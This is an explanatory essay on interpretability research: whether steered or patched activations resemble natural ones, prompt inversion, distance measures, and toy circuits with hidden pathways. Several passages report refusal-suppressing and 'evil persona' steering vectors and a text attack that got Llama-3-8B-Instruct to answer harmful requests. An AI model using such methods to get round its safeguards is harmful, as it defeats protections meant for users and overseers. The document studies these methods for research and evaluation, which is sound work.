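Mishra and colleagues' theorem about steered activations builds on an earlier result about natural ones. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that language models are almost surely injective, which means that two different prompts never give the same activation at their last token. Injectivity here concerns only the inputs that prompts can supply, so it is compatible with the fact that several of a model's components discard information, as normalisation does when it removes most differences in the length of a vector.

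Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's activation when the model has parameters $\theta$. The prompts collide wherever

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

is zero. With the smooth activation functions that most language models use, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. A single parameter setting that separates the two prompts therefore shows that a collision has probability zero when training starts from random parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues build such a setting by hand, with an attention head that makes the last position read the first token on which the prompts differ. They then show that no finite number of gradient descent steps can squeeze the parameters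 into the collision set.

Someone could still design a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no accidental collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

A model would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt. This is impossible because the number of prompts is finite. With a vocabulary $V$ and a limit of $K$ tokens, there are $\sum_{k=1}^{K}|V|^k$ prompts, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes, so the reachable activations take up no volume in activation space. Mishra and colleagues call everything else a "hole". The holes exist because tokens are discrete. When inputs can be any vectors, the building blocks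 of networks can almost always produce any output, according to Nikolaou and colleagues' summary of *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025).

For a random steering vector, Mishra and colleagues' theorem is therefore unsurprising. Real steering vectors aren't random. A researcher computes them from the network's own activations, so a difference of means might conceivably equal the gap between two prompts. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the vector $v$ as a function of the parameters too. In simplified form, the distance to study becomes

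$$g(\theta) = \|r(s';\theta) - r(s;\theta) - v(\theta)\|^2$$

Once the researcher has chosen the contrasting prompts, $v(\theta)$ is a sum of analytic functions, so $g$ is analytic and the earlier argument applies. The only remaining step is to find one parameter setting where $g$ is positive, which is again done by hand.

Their construction assumes that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the second assumption fails for chat models, whose templates put identical tokens at the start and end of every prompt. The theorem probably still holds, because in the hand-built networks a token shared by both sets tends to cancel when the researcher subtracts one set's mean from the other's.

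A researcher could also set the vector to the difference between two runs' activations, so that adding it produces a particular prompt's activation. Whole-state patching does this at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next position almost surely fails to do this. Copying each position's activation separately would avoid the problem, but that is patching rather than steering with a fixed vector.

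### Searching for a matching prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues used injectivity to build an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, a prompt of $N$ tokens needs at most $N|V|$ trials instead of $|V|^N$. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

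Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). They steered with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They recovered every prompt from natural activations, where the distance between the observed activation and the best token's was about zero. With steered activations, the search failed at the first token in every case, and even the best token's activation was well short of a match. Only one token can affect the first position, so trying the whole vocabulary there covers every prompt whose positions line up with the original's. It doesn't cover a match at a later position in a longer prompt.

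They also took the nearest token at each position and put these tokens together. Usually this gave back the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered it as if no one had steered it. They read this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt could imitate. Geometry offers a plainer explanation. Let $h$ be the natural activation and $h'$ the one that a different token would give. After a shift by $v$, the original remains nearer than the alternative whenever

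$$v \cdot (h' - h) < \tfrac{1}{2}\|h' - h\|^2$$

Any $v$ shorter than half the distance to the closest alternative satisfies this, which is why Nikolaou and colleagues can prove that SipIt tolerates noise of that size. A longer $v$ also satisfies it unless $v$ points towards another token's activation. Recovering the original prompt therefore shows that $v$ doesn't turn one token into another, which nobody would expect a refusal vector to do. It is weak evidence about whether the shift is unnatural.

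SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried long prefixes. They placed 1 to 64 example harmful requests, each followed by a steered response, before the test request. They then compared the activations on the test request and its steered response with the steered activations. In the Llama model, the activations matched most closely with no examples, and the distance grew as they added more. With 32 to 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, even though its activations were further from the steered ones. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

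This suggests that long prefixes and steering overcome refusal through different internal mechanisms. But a long prefix changes much more about an activation than refusal, and the total distance includes all of these changes. A prefix could move the activations along the refusal direction exactly as steering does and still produce a larger total distance. Measuring the movement along the steering vector separately would test the claim more directly.

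### What an exact mismatch leaves open

Adding a random vector a billionth of a unit long to a natural activation also produces, with probability one, a vector that differs from every reachable activation. Exact reachability therefore doesn't distinguish a shift too small to noticeably affect later layers from one that garbles the text, so it can't show whether steering did anything unnatural in a sense that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

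Computers also store activations with limited precision, which weakens the counting argument. An activation of 896 numbers at 16 bits each takes 14,336 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 850 tokens than possible activations, and some of those prompts must share one. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) makes a similar count for inputs. If a model has precision $\varepsilon$ and takes $m$ token vectors of $d$ numbers within a radius $r$, it can distinguish at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ inputs. Holes almost certainly still exist, since natural activations cluster in a small part of the space. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounding, but they got similar results with a 4-bit version of the Llama model.

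*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested directly how closely a prompt can approximate steered activations. The method searches for a 20-token suffix that minimises the squared distance between the prompt's activations and the steered ones, summed over four layers and over the template tokens between the user's message and the response. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a German-language steering vector at those token positions made the model answer in German on 90% of 30 English prompts. The optimised suffixes did so on 86.7% without any edit to the activations, and on 96.7% in Qwen3-1.7B. The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusals.

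In a version with one suffix for many prompts, the distance to the steered activation fell quickly for about 100 steps and then levelled off. It is unclear whether the remaining gap is small compared with ordinary differences between natural activations. Closeness also did not fully explain success. On Gemma, one suffix optimised for 20 prompts worked on 73.3% of 30 new ones. This rose to 96.7% when Akar had another model rewrite the suffix into readable text halfway through the search, although the final distance did not change significantly. It was already clear that some prompt could make a model answer in German, and the experiment shows that approximately matching a steered activation can be enough to find one.

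An unreachable activation can even have exactly the effect of a reachable one on a later component. An attention head outputs an average of value vectors, weighted by the attention that each token receives. Suppose that an existing token has weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and that an added prompt token would have $a_p$ and $v_p$. One edited token can replace both if its weight and value are

$$a_t + a_p \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

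Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that such an edit exists if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing the token's value. The match is exact for one head reading from one position. At other positions there can be an error, which grows at most in proportion to the distance between the head's query there and the set of queries that preserve the match. They don't claim that a whole model would respond to the edit as it would to the longer prompt.

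Mishra and colleagues are therefore right that successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. But they sometimes write as if no prompt could, for example when they state that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. That doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns activations, and many different activations can lead to the same text. In one of their own tests, they put a steered response in the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model reproduced it word for word, although its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

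### Which standard suits which claim

A researcher who claims that a direction encodes grammatical number needs the class standard. Moving a singular activation along that direction should give something close to what the network computes for a plural subject in an otherwise similar sentence. Requiring only that the result be likely among all natural activations is too weak, because an edit that changed the tense instead could pass. Exact reachability is too strict, since it would reject a nearly perfect edit for a rounding error. Anthropic's audits also need the class standard. Their steered activations should be compared with activations from scenarios that the model treats as real, whether or not any prompt produces the steered activations exactly.

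Claims about circuits need the context standard. If a researcher claims that an attention head carries grammatical number from the noun to the verb, the test depends on what the head reads at several positions, and activations that never occur together could make it behave unusually. Grant and colleagues add that whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim. A change that does not affect the final output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate step.

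Showing that a user could elicit a behaviour requires finding a prompt that produces it, though the prompt need not reproduce the steered activation. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack on the model's text, using 572 harmful requests and counting replies that contained no standard refusal phrase. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of such replies was 4% without an attack, 93% with the text attack and 99% with steering. For a version trained to resist disturbances to its activations, the share was 0% with the text attack but 91% with steering. Testing with steering alone would have made the two models look almost equally vulnerable. However, the 0% result is for only one attack, and a different prompt might still succeed.

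## Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones

To apply the class standard, a researcher needs a way to measure distance and some idea of how large that distance ordinarily is. Researchers use several measures, but each misses some unnatural activations, and some give certain unnatural activations better scores than natural ones.

### Why edits leave the natural region

Copying part of an activation can produce an unnatural one when the parts depend on one another. In the disc described earlier, copying one coordinate gave an activation $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. This is the largest distance a single copy between two members of a ball can produce in any number of dimensions, because the copied part and the part that stays each have length at most $r$. If every coordinate is copied from a different source, the result can lie $\sqrt{d}\,r$ from the centre in $d$ dimensions,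 or $64r$ when $d$ is 4,096.

Grant and colleagues prove which regions avoid the problem altogether. Let $M$ be a region of activation space, and let $\pi_i(M)$ be the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes in it. A patch takes some coordinates from one member of $M$ and the rest from another. The region is patch-closed if every such patch stays inside it. The theorem is

$$M \text{ is patch-closed} \iff M = \pi_1(M) \times \pi_2(M) \times \dots \times \pi_d(M)$$

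The right-hand side means that $M$ contains every combination of values that its coordinates take separately. If it does, mixing two members always gives another member. For the converse, suppose $M$ is patch-closed, and let each $a_i$ be the $i$-th coordinate of some member $m^{(i)}$. We replace the second coordinate of $m^{(1)}$ with that of $m^{(2)}$, then the third with that of $m^{(3)}$, and so on. Each replacement gives another member of $M$, and the last gives $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$.

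If the region is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes all fail.

This condition is severe because a patch-closed region containing two natural activations that differ in all 4,096 coordinates must contain all $2^{4096}$ mixtures of them. An edit that always swaps the same subspace requires only that every natural value of the swapped part can occur with every natural value of the rest. DAS learns its axes, so it could in principle find some for which this holds. No rotation would help in the toy network, because a circle has the same shape along every pair of perpendicular axes. The theorem guarantees only that some patch leaves the region, so researchers still have to measure how often patches leave it and how far outside it they land.

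Patching can break correlations between coordinates. Suppose that two coordinates each have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.9. A researcher replaces the first coordinate of each activation with its value from an unrelated run. Each coordinate keeps its original distribution, so checking them one at a time would not detect the change, but their correlation falls to zero. Mahalanobis distance, defined below, takes correlation into account, and its average square rises from 2 to $2/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 10.5$. Patching can also break dependence between uncorrelated coordinates. If natural activations cover the toy circle evenly, the two coordinates have zero correlation, yet the first determines the second except for its sign.

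Steering can push an activation outside the natural region just because the added vector is long. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length makes an activation about 1.4 times as long.

The gap can be much larger relative to how far activations naturally move. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model carry out a particular task, with lengths of 210.80 and 20.22 in two models. The median natural changes in activation were 2.74 and 0.78, so the vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long. Steering at the natural length had almost no effect, scoring 0.007 and 0.017 on a scale where patching in the target's activations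 at all later layers scored 1. But patching in the target's natural activation at one layer did no better, so the weak result at natural length isn't specific to steering.

SAE reconstructions also depart from natural activations, in their case because they leave out whatever the SAE's few active features don't capture. Luo and colleagues suggest that the requirement to use few features pushes the reconstructions off the manifold.

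### Scoring one activation at a time

The simplest score is the distance from an edited activation $\hat h$ to the nearest of $N$ natural samples:

$$d_{NN}(\hat h) = \min_i \|\hat h - h_i\|$$

This detects edits that land in empty regions, but it also penalises rare natural activations, because a finite sample contains few others like them. Cosine distance, $1 - \cos(\hat h, h_i)$, is an alternative, but it compares only directions and so misses changes in length, which strong steering often causes.

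Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the natural activations:

$$d_M(\hat h) = \sqrt{(\hat h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat h - \mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures displacement in each direction relative to how much natural activations vary there, so it can detect an edit that breaks a correlation or makes a small move in a direction where natural activations hardly vary. Its main limitation is that it describes the natural region as one ellipsoid. It also needs more samples than dimensions. With 1,000 samples of a 4,096-dimensional activation, the estimated covariance has no inverse, and the researcher has to add a correction that partly determines the measured distance.

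For a curved region, a local description is usually better. The local PCA residual starts from the natural samples nearest to $\hat h$. Let $\mu_n$ be the mean of these neighbours, and let the columns of $Q$ be the few directions in which they vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The residual is the part of the displacement that those directions don't cover:

$$\big\|(I - QQ^\top)(\hat h - \mu_n)\big\|$$

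This measure detects movement off the surface without penalising an activation for falling in a gap between samples along it. But the researcher has to choose the number of directions. The toy circle needs one, because two would make the residual zero everywhere in the plane. The residual can also be small for an activation beyond the edge of its class, if the edit continues in a direction along which the class already varies.

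Local linear reconstruction error measures how well a weighted combination of the neighbours can reproduce the edited activation. In its usual form it is

$$\min_{w}\; \Big\|\hat h - \sum_i w_i h_i\Big\| \quad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the weights can be negative, the combination can lie far beyond the neighbours. A weighted combination of any three points on the toy circle can then equal any point in the plane, including the DAS edit at $(1, 7)$. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this but still allows points inside the circle.

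Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped bump on each natural sample and averages the bumps. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

$$\hat p(\hat h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\hat h - h_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A kernel density estimate can represent a region of any shape, given enough samples. With a very small kernel width $\sigma$, its ranking of activations depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest sample, and with a very large one, on the distance from the samples' mean.

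The toy network shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that natural activations cover the circle evenly and that the sample is large enough to leave no gaps. Two of the measures then give these values:

| Activation | Distance to nearest natural activation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any natural activation | 0 | 1.41 |
| Steering, $\lambda = 1$: (2.5, 4.5) | 0.15 | 1.46 |
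| Subspace patch: (4, 4) | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| DAS edit: (1, 7) | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Steering, $\lambda = 2$: (8, 5) | 4.43 | 2.67 |
| Midpoint of a singular and a plural activation: (0.5, 3.5) | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Average of all natural activations: (0, 0) | 5.00 | 0 |

The midpoint and the average have smaller Mahalanobis distances than any activation the network computes, so they look more ordinary by this measure. Nearest-neighbour distance identifies both as unnatural, but only because the toy example has two dimensions and a dense sample. Cosine distance would be zero for every row except the last, where it is undefined.

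### Why high density doesn't make an activation typical

Even a perfect density estimate can be misleading in high dimensions. For example, a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the width of an activation in Llama-3-8B, has log-density $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ plus a constant, so its density is highest at the mean, $x = 0$.

Samples almost never lie near the mean, though. A sample's squared length is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 4,096 and standard deviation $\sqrt{8192} \approx 90.5$. Sample lengths are therefore about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and fewer than one in a hundred million samples are shorter than 60. Yet the density at the mean is $e^{2048}$, or roughly $10^{889}$, times the density at a typical sample.

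These facts are compatible because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density. The volume within distance $\rho$ of the mean is proportional to $\rho^{4096}$, so the region near the mean contains so little volume that it has almost no probability despite its enormous density.

A rule that accepts any activation with $p(\hat h) \geq \delta$ therefore accepts the mean whenever $\delta$ is low enough for natural samples to pass. This matters because researchers often remove information by replacing an activation with its average (mean ablation). If activations were Gaussian, mean ablation would produce the vector with the highest likelihood, but its length would be one that no natural activation has.

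Nearest-neighbour distance fails here too, because the mean is closer to the natural samples than a new sample typically would be. The mean is only about 64 from each sample, while two independent samples from this Gaussian are typically about 90.5 apart. For the same reason, a kernel density estimate is higher at the mean than at a typical new sample. Halving every activation would also improve all of these scores, since the halved vectors would be about 72 from the samples.

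A better test compares the log-density of an edited activation with the log-densities of held-out natural activations, and rejects the edited activation if its value is unusually low or unusually high. This would reject both the mean and the halved activations. It would still accept the vector $(64, 0, 0, \dots, 0)$, which has the same density as a typical sample although its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean. Checking how far the activation lies from the mean along individual directions would catch this case.

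Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer than 4,096 dimensions. The numbers for real models will therefore be less extreme, but averaging or shrinking activations can still make them score too well.

### Comparing sets of activations

The remaining measures compare a set of edited activations with a set of natural ones. Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the two sets as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

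$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\; \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \|h_i - \hat h_j\|$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total mass that moves between natural activation $h_i$ and edited activation $\hat h_j$. For two sets of equal size, this is equivalent to pairing each edited activation with a different natural one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

Because each natural activation can be matched only once, EMD detects an edit that makes all the edited activations alike. Suppose an edit turned every singular activation in the toy example into the same plural activation, $(4, 3)$. Every nearest-neighbour distance would be zero, even though the edit had erased all other differences between the sentences. The EMD from the two plural activations used earlier, $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$, would be about 2.2.

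EMD is hard to estimate from small samples in high dimensions. Suppose an edit shifts every point drawn from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian by 6.4, a tenth of its typical length and the same proportion Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The true EMD is 6.4. But two natural points are already about 90.5 apart, and the shift is almost perpendicular to the difference between them, so an edited point is typically only about 90.7 from a natural one. Subtracting the distance between natural points leaves about 0.2 instead of 6.4. With squared distances, the subtraction leaves about $6.4^2 \approx 41$, the square of the true EMD.

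Grant and colleagues write their formula with ordinary distances and estimate it with the Sinkhorn method, a fast approximation, using the GeomLoss software package. The setting they report, $p = 2$, makes GeomLoss use half the squared distance. This is the safer choice, but it means their values aren't ordinary distances between activations.

Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two sets. Researchers usually report it in squared form:

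$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu - \hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2\big(\Sigma\hat\Sigma\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The first term measures the shift in the mean, and the second measures changes in spread and correlation, including the correlations that patching breaks. Neither depends on any other aspect of the distributions' shape, so a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the toy circle would have a Fréchet distance of zero from it, even though the cloud is densest at the centre, where the circle has no points.

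EMD and Fréchet distance can hide a few extreme edits among many ordinary ones. To tell whether a particular edit is implausible, a researcher also needs the scores of individual activations, preferably with their full range.

### How far apart natural activations are

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two samples of natural activations also differ. Luo and colleagues, for example, measured the Fréchet distance between SAE reconstructions and real activations at the middle layer of two Llama models, using 50,000 activations for each comparison. As a baseline, they also measured the distance between two separate sets of real activations.

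| Model | Dimensions | Real against real | SAE reconstruction against real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 0.22 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 2.60 | 6.91 |

Two sets of real activations from the larger model were further apart than reconstructions were from real activations in the smaller model. Without this baseline distance between real sets, a reader could take an edit's score of 2.60 in the larger model as evidence of damage.

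The baseline shows that the reconstructions depart from natural activations in both models, but not in which model they depart more. The reconstruction score is nine times the baseline in the smaller model and less than three times the baseline in the larger, but it exceeds the baseline by more in the larger model (4.3 against 1.8). The models' activations may differ in scale, and their SAEs differ in size (0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters).

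The baseline has to use the same number of samples as the comparison with edited activations, since sampling error shrinks as samples grow. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so estimating it from even 50,000 activations leaves considerable error. The baseline sample also has to be separate from the reference set. Otherwise, each natural activation would be its own nearest neighbour and score zero. Luo and colleagues took only one token from each document, which avoids counting several similar activations from the same text as independent evidence.

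The reference set also has to come from the class the edit is meant to produce, since an edit that changes nothing would score perfectly against natural activations in general.

In the steering example, the EMD between the singular pair, $(-3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$, and the plural pair, $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$, is about 5.6 before steering. Adding the mean difference, $(5.5, 0.5)$, moves the singular pair to $(2.5, 4.5)$ and $(1.5, 3.5)$ and reduces the EMD to about 2.1. The steered activations are much closer to the plural ones but still don't match them.

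Comparing means would not have revealed the remaining gap. Mean-difference steering at $\lambda = 1$ moves the average of one class exactly onto the average of the other, as long as the averages are taken over the same activations that produced the vector. In the toy example, both averages are now $(2, 4)$, but one steered activation is 5.1 from the origin and the other is 3.8. Adding a constant vector can't change the spread around the average, so the steered activations keep the spread of the singular sentences.

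### What common methods do to real models

Grant and colleagues applied EMD to three widely used kinds of edit. For each, they took the distance between natural and edited activations and subtracted the distance between two natural samples:

$$\text{divergence} = \mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H}, \hat{\mathcal{H}}) - \mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{H}')$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{H}'$ are separate natural samples, and $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ contains the edited activations.

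| Edit | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every layer | 100 contexts, 4 token positions in each |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 edited and 2,000 natural activations |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca, the layer used in the original experiment | 1,000 edited and 1,000 natural activations |

The mean-difference experiment repeated work by Feng and Steinhardt on how a language model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. Adding or subtracting a vector changes which items the model treats as a pair. Grant and colleagues compared the edited activations with natural ones from contexts in which the items really were paired the other way round, which are the right activations to compare against. The third experiment repeated work by Wu and colleagues that applied Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also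 learns how many dimensions to swap, to Alpaca, a language model based on Llama.

All three methods produced activations that diverged from natural ones. Mean-difference patching did so even though it changed the model's behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues computed seven other measures, including nearest-neighbour distances, the local PCA residual, local linear reconstruction error and kernel density.

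These results are good evidence that unnatural activations aren't limited to one technique, but we can't use them to rank the techniques. The experiments used different layers, tasks and reference sets, and the scale of activations can vary greatly between layers. The score for mean-difference patching is an average over all layers, while the SAE score comes from a single layer, the only one for which Grant and colleagues found a ready-made SAE. The samples are also small for activations with about 4,000 dimensions. In the mean-difference experiment, the four activations from each context are probably not independent, so the effective sample may be closer to 100 than to 400.

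Grant and colleagues also plotted the natural and edited activations in two dimensions. For mean-difference patching, they plotted layer 10 because it had the lowest divergence of any layer by EMD, but they caution that this score did not necessarily match how far apart the two sets of activations looked in the plots.

The disagreement isn't surprising, because the plots show only the two directions in which the combined natural and edited activations vary most. Suppose that natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 in each of two directions and 0.1 in a third, and that an edit moves every activation by 2 in the third direction. The plot would show only the first two directions, where the natural and edited activations would overlap completely. The EMD would be 2, which looks small beside a natural spread of 10, but the Mahalanobis distance would show that the edit moved each activation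 by 20 standard deviations.

A plot can also exaggerate the difference between natural and edited activations. If an edit moves every activation far in one direction, that direction becomes one of the plot's two axes. The two sets then appear as separate clouds, even if they match in every other direction.

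## Deciding whether a departure matters

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious if it sets off computations that don't occur on natural inputs. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another, so classifying it requires knowing what the edit is meant to show.

### Changes that later layers ignore

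If the next step of a network multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ changes nothing, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any function $\psi$, such as all the layers after the edit. The behavioural null-space of $\psi$ on a set of activations $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\,\}$$

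In the toy network, where $z = h_1 + 2h_2 - 7.5$, this includes every multiple of $(2, -1)$. Adding a hundred times that vector to the singular activation $(-3, 4)$ gives $(197, -96)$, and $z$ stays at $-2.5$. If the network also has the hidden unit described earlier, which switches on when $h_2$ exceeds 6, subtracting three times the same vector gives $(-9, 7)$ and switches the unit on, so adding a vector can be harmless even when subtracting it is not.

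Even the move to $(197, -96)$ is harmless only for claims about $z$. It raises the contribution from $h_1$ by 200 and lowers that from $h_2$ by 200, so a researcher who used it to estimate how much each number normally contributes would get a badly wrong answer.

Grant and colleagues also describe a harmless case in which two variables normally vary together. Suppose that later layers use only the sign of variable $b$, and that $b$ is about 2 when variable $a$ is low and about 9 when $a$ is high. Copying $b = 2$ into a run where $a$ is high produces a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same. The unnatural pair doesn't undermine a claim about which directions encode $a$ and $b$.

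They argue that no list of harmless departures can be complete, because which departures are harmless depends on the claim. A researcher may even edit the null-space on purpose to check that it really is null.

### A circuit with a normally silent unit

Their main example of a pernicious departure is small enough to work through by hand. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, whose outputs are

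$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

Units of this kind, which replace negative values with zero, are called ReLU units. The score $s$ is the sum of the three outputs. The circuit answers A if $s$ is positive and B otherwise, and each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class means:

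$$\mu_A - \mu_B = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$$

| Activation | $h$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
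| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit changes the answer to A in both cases. Grant and colleagues conclude that it does so only by activating a hidden pathway, which they define as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in the relevant context but affects behaviour under an edit. Their conclusion is right for case 1, where the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations.

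It isn't right for case 2, where unit 3 stays inactive and the score comes from unit 1, which class A uses naturally. The three units' outputs are exactly those of A, case 1, so any layer that reads only these outputs will produce the same output as it would in that natural run. The edit is still misleading about why unit 1 fires, because a quarter of a point of its input comes from the fourth number in the activation, which is zero throughout class A.

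Case 1 also shows that a change can leave the output unchanged and still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer. The edited activation has the same score as A, case 2, so the difference between them, $(0.5, -0.5, 0, -0.5)$, is in the behavioural null-space if $X$ contains only that natural activation. But the score comes from unit 2 in the natural run and from unit 3 in the edited one. If $X$ also includes A, case 1, the change is no longer in the null-space, because it raises that activation's score from 0.25 to 0.75.

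### Why projecting the activation back is a poor test

Grant and colleagues project the edited activations onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. The answer returns to B, and they take this as confirmation that the departure caused the original effect.

The hull here is the line segment of points $(t, 1-t, 1, 0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The score along it is

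$$s(t) = \max(0,\; 0.5t - 0.25) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - t)$$

This is zero only at $t = 0.5$, the mean of A. Both edited activations project onto that point, which is the only member of the hull that the circuit doesn't assign to class A. The projection also removes the effect in case 2, where no hidden unit was involved. It does so partly because the hull contains averages that are unlike any natural activation.

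A small change to the data reverses the result of the projection test. If class A has three case-1 examples for every two of case 2, its mean becomes $(0.6, 0.4, 1, 0)$. Editing case 1 of class B then gives $(0.6, 0.4, 1, -0.5)$, whose score of 0.5 still comes entirely from unit 3. But its projection, $(0.6, 0.4, 1, 0)$, scores 0.05, so the circuit still outputs A. The edit would now pass the test even though it works only through the hidden unit.

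Switching unit 3 off and running the circuit again is a more direct test. In the original example, the score falls from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 and stays at 0.25 in case 2. But the researcher has to know which unit to suspect.

### Changes that appear only in some contexts

An edit can also look harmless in every context the researcher tries and then change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third answer, C, and a number $c$ that stands for the context. In terms of the three units' outputs, the new scores are

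$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

The highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter.

| Activation | $y_A$ | $y_B$ | $y_C$ | Answer becomes C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.5$ |
| B, either case | 0 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |
| B, case 1, edited | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 0.5$ | $c > 0.75$ |
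| B, case 2, edited | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |

When $c$ is at most 0.75, the edited version of B (case 1) gives the expected answer, A. Above 0.75 it gives C, although no natural activation gives C unless $c$ is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues mention only that no natural activation can give C when $c$ is below 1.) The edited version of B (case 2) has no dormant change, because its unit outputs match those of a natural activation.

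In this example, the researcher could have noticed the problem in any context by looking at all three scores, because the edit raises $y_C$ by 0.5 even when A wins. Comparing the full output distribution with that of natural class-A runs is an easy check, but it won't catch every dormant change. If a ReLU held $y_C$ at zero until its input became positive, the edited and natural scores for C would be identical whenever $c$ was 0.5 or less.

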